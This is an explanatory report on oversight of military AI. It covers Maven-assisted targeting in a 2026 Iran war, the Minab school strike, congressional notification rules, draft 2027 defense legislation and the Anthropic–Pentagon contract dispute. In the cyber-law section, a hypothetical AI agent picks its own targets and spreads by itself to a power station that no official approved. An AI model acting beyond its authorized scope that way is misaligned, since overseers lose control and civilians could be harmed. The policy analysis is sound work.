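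In July, Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned weapons and defenses against them, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). The officials in charge of getting autonomous weapons to the troops have been moving closer to the top of the department, while the office in charge of Responsible AI moved down a level in August 2025.

The November memo calls for talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and a first working version of the headquarters by October 1. At the commander's confirmation hearing, senators could ask in public, before the command starts work, who will test its weapons and who can stop one that fails.

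## What could overseers learn about AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war?

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, heavily strained the Pentagon's internal checks on AI. American staffs used Maven to help choose targets from the first day, and one of the first strikes hit a school. Legislators and reporters have since learned a good deal about the school and the campaign's pace, but much less about what Maven showed its users before they approved the strike.

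### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon and Palantir have demonstrated Maven in public, so outsiders know roughly how it works. Two useful guides are CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the Army corps that helped develop the system.

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked under some trees. The video enters Maven alongside satellite pictures, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, trained on examples to recognize objects, search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then does the first human check, which is limited to confirming or correcting the models' identification of the object.

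Next, the staff work out exactly where the launcher is, remove any targets they cannot lawfully attack and rank the rest. Sensitive targets need an extra review. In a January 2023 exercise, the Army corps and Central Command showed that they could finish this review within two hours, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Maven also suggests which aircraft or launcher should attack, comparing factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one and sends a request up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the staff watch the results through the same sensors and can store their damage assessment in Maven.

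Large language models let analysts ask questions about all this material in ordinary English. The models can also search for patterns across thousands of detections and propose courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the model Maven used for this.

How Central Command arranged these steps for Iran is known mainly from officials' remarks and press reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. News reports also say that the military used Claude through Maven during the war. The public does not know how many people had to approve a typical target, or how senior they were. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a single user can go from a yellow box to a strike order on one screen, so the number of approvals depends on the command's procedures more than on the software.

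Staff may also load a building into Maven, along with other candidates, because an intelligence database has listed it as a barracks for years. The analyst who checks yellow boxes may then have nothing to check, and the strike will hit a barracks only if the old entry is still true.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven therefore provide little information about such targets. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures are also too old to describe the models in use in 2026.

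### One target every 86 seconds

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Central Command's own total for the campaign is more than 13,000, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The speed also protected American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

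A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one about every 86 seconds. If a team of 20 reviewers, the size the Army used in its exercises, had worked in parallel without a break, each reviewer could have spent about 29 minutes on a target. Probasco reports that Army leaders have hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, which would leave each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

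These averages don't show how carefully anyone checked a particular target. The real number of reviewers is not public, and staffs can prepare the targets for an opening attack long before it begins. An average can also hide large differences between targets. If the 20 reviewers had spent ten minutes on each of 900 easy targets, they would have had more than three hours for each of the other 100. Extra time also helps only if reviewers use it to look at new information, because an officer can reread an outdated file for half an hour and still approve the wrong building.

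Overseers would learn more from rejection rates and logs of what reviewers looked at than from the count of targets. Civilians also can't judge from that count whether a campaign is achieving its purpose. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

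### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials reported more than 175 dead. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound.

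Reuters reported on March 5 that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the school strike, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recalled in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The *New York Times* reported a similar preliminary finding on March 11, and the next day Human Rights Watch called for reform and accountability in *Iran* (2026). President Trump blamed Iran in March, and said on June 24, "I don't think it was us."

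The fullest account of the causes comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation published on September 18. Torpey (2026) summarized their claims in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. The officials may have wanted to shift blame, but anyone can check part of their story against satellite images.

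Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. US databases still listed the site as military, although walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That may explain planners' interest in the area, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that, according to experts, the location did not make the school a legitimate target.

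An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike apparently never saw this warning, so O'Connor's summary of the press reports may be wrong to call such warnings "ignored". An officer who read the note and dismissed it would be an obvious person to discipline, but if the note never reached him, the fault lies more with whoever left the two systems unconnected. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the main database and its delayed replacement, answered only that its analysts work thoroughly, according to The Decoder. Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with Google Maps and alerts a person if the two don't match.

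The third explanation is that people relied too much on AI. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had reported the opposite from its sources. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even if Maven didn't mistake a school for a barracks, people may have skipped a check that they assumed the software had done. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify failures it did not create.

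A key question is whether Maven could have warned its users. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to set them up properly would itself breach the legal duty to take feasible precautions. But Palantir later added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version lacked at least some of them. Investigators could settle this by examining the version of Maven in use on the day of the strike and the instructions its users had received.

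Decisions made far above the analysts also mattered. The administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation. The military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Civilian leaders can set both the scale of an attack and the size of these teams, so it would be wrong to blame only the software.

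Militaries made similar mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the larger risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. He also said militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

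### The companies' replies

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the information it feeds into Maven. That may be a fair reading of the contracts, but if users believed the software was checking the data and Palantir believed the users were, neither may have checked it. Palantir also has close ties to the military. Several former senior officers now work for the company, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

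The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Anthropic was by then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. It is plausible that he didn't know, since the model runs on classified networks. But this also means that legislators can't count on the company that built a model to tell them how the military used it.

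### What people asked for and what they received

Senators from both parties tried to get the Pentagon's report by restricting travel funds. If it became law, the Senate's draft of the yearly defense policy act, filed in June, would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office to 25 percent of its travel funds until he handed over the unredacted investigation and supporting documents. The draft set the same condition for investigations of several other strikes, including three in Yemen in April 2025, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

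| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | What they received | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than 120 House Democrats | The role of Maven and other AI in identifying the school site | No public answer by September 20 | Torpey |
| June | Senators of both parties | The unredacted investigation and supporting documents | Nothing by June 18 | ABC News |
| July 13 | More than two dozen Democratic senators | Unclassified findings within a week, a briefing and a plan to prevent a repeat | "The investigation is ongoing" | Stewart and Ali |
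| September 16 | The House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission | Testimony on military AI and human rights | Warnings from outside experts | Oliverio |
| September 18 | Bloomberg | The Pentagon's response to its findings | No comment beyond saying the inquiry continued | Torpey |

The September 16 hearing covered more than Minab. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to stop it, and said that person often lacks the information to challenge it. Her testimony gave legislators good questions to ask about the strike, but the commission cannot write legislation, and the Pentagon holds the files that contain the answers.

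The inquiry seems to have been nearly finished for most of this time. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. ABC News reported that the investigators were believed to have finished in May. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. O'Connor found them still unreleased on November 26, and there was no public sign of them in early December, more than nine months after the strike.

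Some delay is normal in a complicated wartime investigation, and parts of the report probably have to stay secret, but neither reason explains why the Pentagon could not publish a short unclassified summary, as the senators had asked. Voters knew about the strike when they went to the polls, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses. But voters had no official account of who was responsible or whether AI had played a part.

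The press quickly established the basic facts about the school because reporters could compare satellite images, watch videos and talk to people in Minab. The Associated Press did this for a reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July. Similar reporting had exposed the mistake in Kabul in 2021. But outsiders depend on leaks or the Pentagon to learn what Maven displayed to an officer in Tampa and how long he looked at it.

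Overseers may also learn about military AI by accident. To defend one of Elon Musk's data centers in a federal lawsuit, the administration revealed that the military had used Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, in its strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

Maven's role in an earlier strike became public only years later. In 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State's leader in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Any investigator unaware of Maven's role would not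 have known to ask why the software had picked out the vehicle.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Washington Institute notes that Israel has used AI-assisted targeting systems, including Gospel and Lavender, for years. The most detailed public account of Lavender came from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner, Local Call. In April 2024, the two outlets reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target.

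The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law.

The officer's account of taking 20 seconds is better evidence about human review than the 29 minutes calculated for Iran, because he was describing what he did, though it may not be typical. The denial is hard to test from outside, because the same software could be described as a database that gives people scores or as a system that "identifies" militants, depending on how analysts used the scores. The Pentagon, by contrast, openly promotes Maven and says it helped choose targets in Iran, so American investigators don't have to prove that the system exists or what it is for. They can start by asking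 for its records from February 28.

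## What are legislatures told, and what could they require?

Investigators who want Maven's records from February 28 have to ask the Pentagon for them. For some secret operations, though, American law requires the executive branch to inform certain members of Congress unasked. Congress wrote these laws for operations that people plan and carry out. The part of the government that runs an operation largely determines who in Congress is told about it, and whether they are told before or after.

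### Who hears about secret operations?

The strictest rules cover covert action. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve each operation in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and can't approve something that has already happened. The president must report it in writing to the two intelligence committees before the operation starts. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that these rules also apply to covert actions that use cyber capabilities.

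In extraordinary circumstances, the president may report a covert action finding only to the gang of eight. Congress tightened this exception in 2010. The president must give written reasons for using it, and within 180 days must either show the finding to all members of the intelligence committees or give written reasons for continuing to withhold it. Meanwhile, the other members are entitled to know that the finding exists and to receive a general description of it. The president must also record which members received the finding and when. Such a record would not have settled the dispute over what the CIA told Nancy Pelosi in her 2002 briefing on interrogation.

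The president can also skip advance notice altogether. The law then requires the president to give the committees an explanation "in a timely fashion" but sets no deadline.

"Traditional" military activities are exempt from the covert action rules. The defense secretary reports on them to the defense committees (armed services and appropriations in both chambers), usually afterward. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* sets a deadline of 48 hours after the operation, which Congress added in 2016. Malik and colleagues describe the category of sensitive military operations as centered on killing or capturing specific people, so it fits a raid on a named militant much better than an air campaign against thousands of sites.

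Cyber operations have their own reporting rules. Every three months, officials from the Pentagon's policy office, Cyber Command and the Joint Chiefs brief the defense committees on all offensive and significant defensive operations of the previous quarter. The U.S. Code requires them to explain any new presidential directives or delegations of authority, and to bring a classified "placemat" summarizing the main points.

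The deadline is shorter for riskier cyber operations. A section of the U.S. Code that Congress first passed in 2017 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist group or a country that US forces are not openly fighting, and if officials see a medium or high risk of consequences such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The secretary can add other operations to the category. A separate rule requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses any cyber weapon that it has approved as lawful.

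### Following one AI operation through the rules

Suppose a foreign factory is building drones for a hostile militia and the president wants to stop it quietly. An AI agent will get into the factory's network and decide for itself which machines to disable. Officials approve the operation on March 1, and the agent runs from March 15 to March 25.

| Who runs it, and how | Who in Congress hears | When |
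|---|---|---|
| CIA, covert action | Both intelligence committees | Before March 15 |
| CIA, covert action with restricted notice | Eight leaders | Before March 15 |
| Cyber Command, sensitive operation | Defense committees | By March 27 |
| Cyber Command, not sensitive, but the agent is an approved cyber weapon | Defense committees | Within 48 hours of its use |
| Cyber Command, neither | Defense committees | At a quarterly briefing after March 31 |

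The executive has considerable choice between these routes. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats a secret military cyber operation as a traditional military activity if, for example, it defends against attacks or belongs to an approved plan made in anticipation of hostilities. The attack on the factory could plausibly qualify. There may be good reasons to give the job to Cyber Command, but the law would then not entitle any legislator to hear about the operation before it begins.

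Even specialists can find the boundaries confusing. *The Bloody Nose* (2019), an article about the rule on sensitive cyber operations, imagines a government lawyer whose agency has just supported a military cyber operation. An angry e-mail arrives from the staff of an intelligence committee, who think the agency broke the law by not telling the committee about the operation.

AI makes the deadlines harder to apply. The 48-hour deadline for notice of a sensitive operation runs from the end of the operation, which is easy to identify when a team breaks into a network, does its work and leaves. But an AI agent might stay in the factory's network for a year and disable a machine whenever someone repairs one. If the secretary treats that year as a single operation, the notice could arrive a year after the first damage. The rule on cyber weapons would require earlier notice, but only if the agent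 counts as a cyber weapon.

None of the cyber rules requires the notice to mention that AI was involved, or what the agent was free to decide. A committee could learn that the operation had disabled the factory but not that software had picked the machines.

The covert action law requires the president to report any significant change in an operation. But if the agent spread by itself to the power station that supplies the factory, the operation would have changed a great deal without any official deciding to change it, and the president could report the change only after somebody noticed it.

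### What other parliaments may not see

Malik and colleagues examined whether legislatures could receive earlier notice of operations like this one. They compared six oversight bodies and asked, among other things, whether each could lawfully receive a report on a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its approval. Five of the six have some legal claim to secret information, but the same laws often exclude ongoing operations.

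| Country and body | Main obstacle to such a report |
|---|---|
| United States, intelligence committees | None for covert action, but military operations go to other committees |
| Britain, Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
| Australia, Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes all particular operations, whether past, present or proposed |
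| France, Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany, Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It covers the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India, Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to secret briefings |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the American committees, could lawfully receive the report today. They say this is because governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress.

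This conclusion depends on how the researchers read the statutes. They scored the bodies themselves, without independent human coders. As a check, they had three separate instances of a language model score the same bodies, and all three agreed that only the United States clearly qualified. But the models matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53 percent of cases, and they often disagreed with one another about whether a body can compel officials to give evidence. Models that learned from similar texts may share misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers would be.

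The paper also misstates American law. It says a single quarterly briefing covers all the military's cyber activity, and it leaves out both 48-hour rules. The defense committees already receive written notice of some individual cyber operations, so the American gap is smaller than the paper suggests and is mostly about timing. This supports the finding that the United States is the exception.

Another limitation is that, except in India's case, the paper scored committees that oversee intelligence agencies, although armed forces will run many of the operations it warns about. A country's defense committee, or its whole parliament, may have powers that the table doesn't show.

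### A notice within 72 hours

The paper proposes a law that would require a notice within 72 hours whenever officials authorize an offensive cyber operation by a system that can act without human approval of each attack. The law would apply only to operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and weighed the likely harm against the military benefit. It would also identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but leave out the underlying secret evidence.

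In the factory example, the committee would hear by March 4, 11 days before the agent started. For a two-hour operation that officials approve and launch on the same day, the committee would hear sooner under the existing 48-hour rule. The proposal's main advantage is therefore that its deadline is counted from a decision, which has a clear date even if the agent runs for a year.

A written notice is easy to fill with reassuring phrases. Malik and colleagues would let the committee privately question the technical staff who reviewed the operation. They argue that writing one false memo takes little effort, but several engineers would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They admit that nobody has tested this in secret oversight. The officials behind the Iran-Contra network lied to committee leaders in person, though those leaders were not questioning engineers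 about a log.

An executive could also avoid the duty by never formally deciding that an operation meets the conditions. The paper proposes attaching the duty to the authorization itself, so that approving the operation is enough to trigger it.

Canada already has something close to the compromise the paper recommends. Its committee of parliamentarians can review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. The paper's proposal would also require the executive to hand over the authorization record at the start, so that someone outside the executive has a copy even while the review is delayed.

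The case for such a law rests partly on Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and became public in 2010. Malik and colleagues write that nobody briefed a congressional committee before the United States and Israel used it. But they rely on journalists' reconstructions, and a secret briefing might have left no public trace.

### Germany's vote

Germany's weak score in the table is misleading in one respect, because its parliament has a stronger power than a right to be notified. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag, the lower house, must approve armed deployments abroad, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government's request must describe the mission, area, legal basis, planned duration, cost, maximum number of soldiers and capabilities of the force. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it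 can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency the government may act first but must then ask for approval without delay.

A chancellor usually has the majority needed to win these votes, but not always comfortably. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder had to combine the vote on joining the American-led campaign against terrorism with a vote of confidence in his government, and he won with only two votes to spare. The procedure's main effect is to make the government explain a mission publicly and seek approval again when the mandate runs out. American presidents, by contrast, have often sent forces into hostilities without a vote in Congress.

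AI would weaken the troop ceiling in a German mandate, because the Bundestag would learn very little from a limit of 500 soldiers about a mission in which 20 people direct thousands of drones. But the government's request must also describe the force's capabilities, so the Bundestag could insist on knowing which autonomous weapons are being sent and what they may attack. The procedure works less well for cyber operations, because a public vote would warn the target and it is harder to say that Germany has deployed armed forces abroad when an AI agent runs on a server in Bonn.

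### The defense policy bills for 2027

Congress regulates the weapons themselves as well as individual operations. It requires a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the report must list approvals, waivers, systems under review and those that officials declined to approve. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Unclassified reports aren't always published, which may be why outsiders still know so little about the Pentagon's reviews. The defense policy act for 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver of the senior review under Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service.

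The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would go much further. Liang reports that it largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. It also borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

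| Subject | What the Senate draft would require | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", now as a matter of law | What counts as appropriate? |
| Shutdown | A way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safes that allow manual control | Can a drone without a radio link comply? |
| Records | Data and logic behind the selection of targets | Will anyone outside the command hold a copy? |
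| Incidents | A central store of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Will commands report their own mistakes? |
| Testing | Checks by the operational test office against adaptive enemies | Can an office facing a proposed two-thirds budget cut do this? |
| Domestic surveillance | Protections less specific than in other Democratic bills | Which uses would remain legal? |
| Nuclear weapons | A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate | Should AI help choose the targets? |

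A requirement to record the data and logic behind target selection would have helped the Minab investigators most, because they could have checked whether Maven had displayed any sign that the intelligence was old. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the review process as covering "AI capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. If that includes targeting software, Maven would be subject to review even though it falls outside the Pentagon's directive.

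The committee's summary also lists a study of whistleblower protections and of the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements. Both matter because insiders have exposed many secret programs. Another provision could weaken oversight. It would let companies break into foreign networks on Cyber Command's behalf, under its authority, to gain and keep access. The 48-hour rule covers operations that "the armed forces" carry out to achieve an effect, so Congress might learn of a company's preparatory work only in the quarterly briefing.

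The House text is much shorter. It requires the Pentagon to update its own directive, covering many of the same subjects, but leaves most of the wording to the department. The exception is incidents, for which the House committee's draft included the tracking program described earlier. Liang describes the House approach overall as more deferential to the Pentagon.

The House version would be easier to adjust as the technology changes. But the officials a directive restrains can rewrite it, as President Trump's order in June showed. Only Congress can change a statute, and because it passes a defense policy act every year, it can correct a bad rule fairly soon.

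Neither version solves the problem of vague wording. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that a system can meet a requirement for human judgment over the use of force without having a human in the loop. If Congress copies the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law without defining it, the phrase will be as hard to enforce as it is in the directive. The Senate's more specific requirements, such as keeping records, would be easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether the records exist.

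Another Senate bill includes a standard that testers could measure. According to a summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, the bill would ban autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The defense secretary could waive the ban for a particular system after certifying that circumstances are extraordinary and that the system's error rate is no higher than that of trained people in the same conditions. Congress would hear about each waiver within five days. Measuring error rates would take many trials, but comparing them with people's is a much clearer test than whether human judgment and supervision are "appropriate".

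### Where the bill stood in December

The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 on June 10, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). On July 14, the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on July 22.

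In September, POGO (2026), a watchdog group, expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a joint text, perhaps using the Senate committee's draft in place of a bill passed by the full Senate. By early December there was no public sign that they had finished. Negotiators could still drop the AI rules. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

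The president's party lost ground in the November elections, which could matter as much as the bill. The majority party in each chamber picks the committee chairs, who decide what to investigate and have the strongest say over subpoenas. In October, two Democrats had to request a private briefing on AI records. As chairs, they could demand the documents. But a new majority can't overcome a presidential veto by itself, so it could investigate military AI more easily than regulate it.

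### The case against writing limits into law

Commanders may fear that such rules would slow their forces in a fight. The delay would depend heavily on the details. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defenses that have to react instantly. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, five seconds per target would add up to about 28 minutes. But if one operator had to approve simultaneous attacks by 60 drones, the last drone would wait five minutes, and its target might be gone.

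Five seconds is also very little time to find a mistake, a quarter of the roughly 20 seconds the Israeli officer described spending on each target. The group argues that without at least a few seconds the operator becomes a rubber stamp, but a minimum delay doesn't guarantee that the operator will check anything.

The Senate's shutdown rule could restrict American forces more than requirements to keep records and report incidents, which need not delay any strikes. If the rule means that an operator must always be able to take manual control, it would prohibit drones that keep attacking after an enemy jams their radio links. Russia's V2U reportedly has this capability, so American forces would lack something an opponent has. If a drone can satisfy the rule by stopping after a set time or at the edge of an approved area, the rule would be much less restrictive. Congress should add a sentence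 specifying which meaning it intends, because otherwise the Pentagon's lawyers will decide.

Presidents and their lawyers may also object that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and that Congress can't direct a battle. On this view, a law that sets when an operator must stop a drone is an order to troops in combat. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the forces and "to make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". When the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

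A general rule about equipment, passed before a war, seems well within Congress's powers. A rule about how long an operator must wait during an attack is closer to tactics, which is a good reason to allow waivers. A duty to report is the easiest to defend, because it leaves the president free to act.

Presidents have sometimes resisted even requirements to notify Congress. In May 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo Bay detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. It argued that waiting would have endangered the soldier's life. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but its finding carried no penalty. Congress could strengthen a notice rule for AI by making some funding depend on compliance, as senators tried to do with Hegseth's travel budget.

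### What voters would accept

Legislators are more likely to press for these rules if voters care about them. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, Germany and China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

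In all nine countries, people rated the fully autonomous system lowest and preferred nonlethal uses to lethal ones, but they did not strongly oppose any of the six uses. On a scale from 1 to 7, the only average below the midpoint of 4 was Britain's 3.89 for the autonomous system. The question described a defensive weapon, so one that seeks out targets would probably have been rated lower.

People's opinions of military AI depended mostly on what they thought of AI in general. Someone who rated AI's benefits to society two points higher tended to rate its military uses about 0.9 points higher, other things being equal. People more willing to accept military force were also more supportive. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to overall support, though it lowered support for the autonomous weapon. Surprisingly, people who saw greater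 risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country needs a powerful technology that its rivals have, but the survey can't confirm that.

The researchers expect public pressure on military AI to be "selective", strongest against fully autonomous killing and weaker elsewhere. The survey is a limited guide to legislators' incentives. It took place in January 2026, before the school strike in Minab. Respondents were asked what they find appropriate, not what they vote on or whether they want their representatives to see the records.

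Even so, the results suggest that legislators could win more public support by restricting weapons that kill on their own than by supervising software that recommends targets to people. Such software currently affects far more strikes, but supervising it is the kind of routine oversight that Zegart found rarely wins votes in the case of intelligence. The Iran war may have changed this for a while, because legislators can now use a school as an example when they explain what a target list is for.

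## Who sets the limits when a private company supplies the AI?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already written two limits on military use into its contracts while Congress was still drafting its own. The Pentagon could use the models for intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work. The company and the government still disagree about whether Anthropic was interfering with civilian control of the military or only declining to sell something.

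### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest public record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes e-mails, memos and posts from both sides. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had special versions called Claude Gov. The two limits caused no obvious trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

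In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its department-wide platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In e-mails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

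On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to the military and declare it a supply chain risk, or he might treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defense.

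Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A day later the United States went to war with Iran, and the military was reportedly still using Claude inside Maven.

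The formal justification came afterward. Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, although Pentagon rules give that job to the undersecretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael e-mailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

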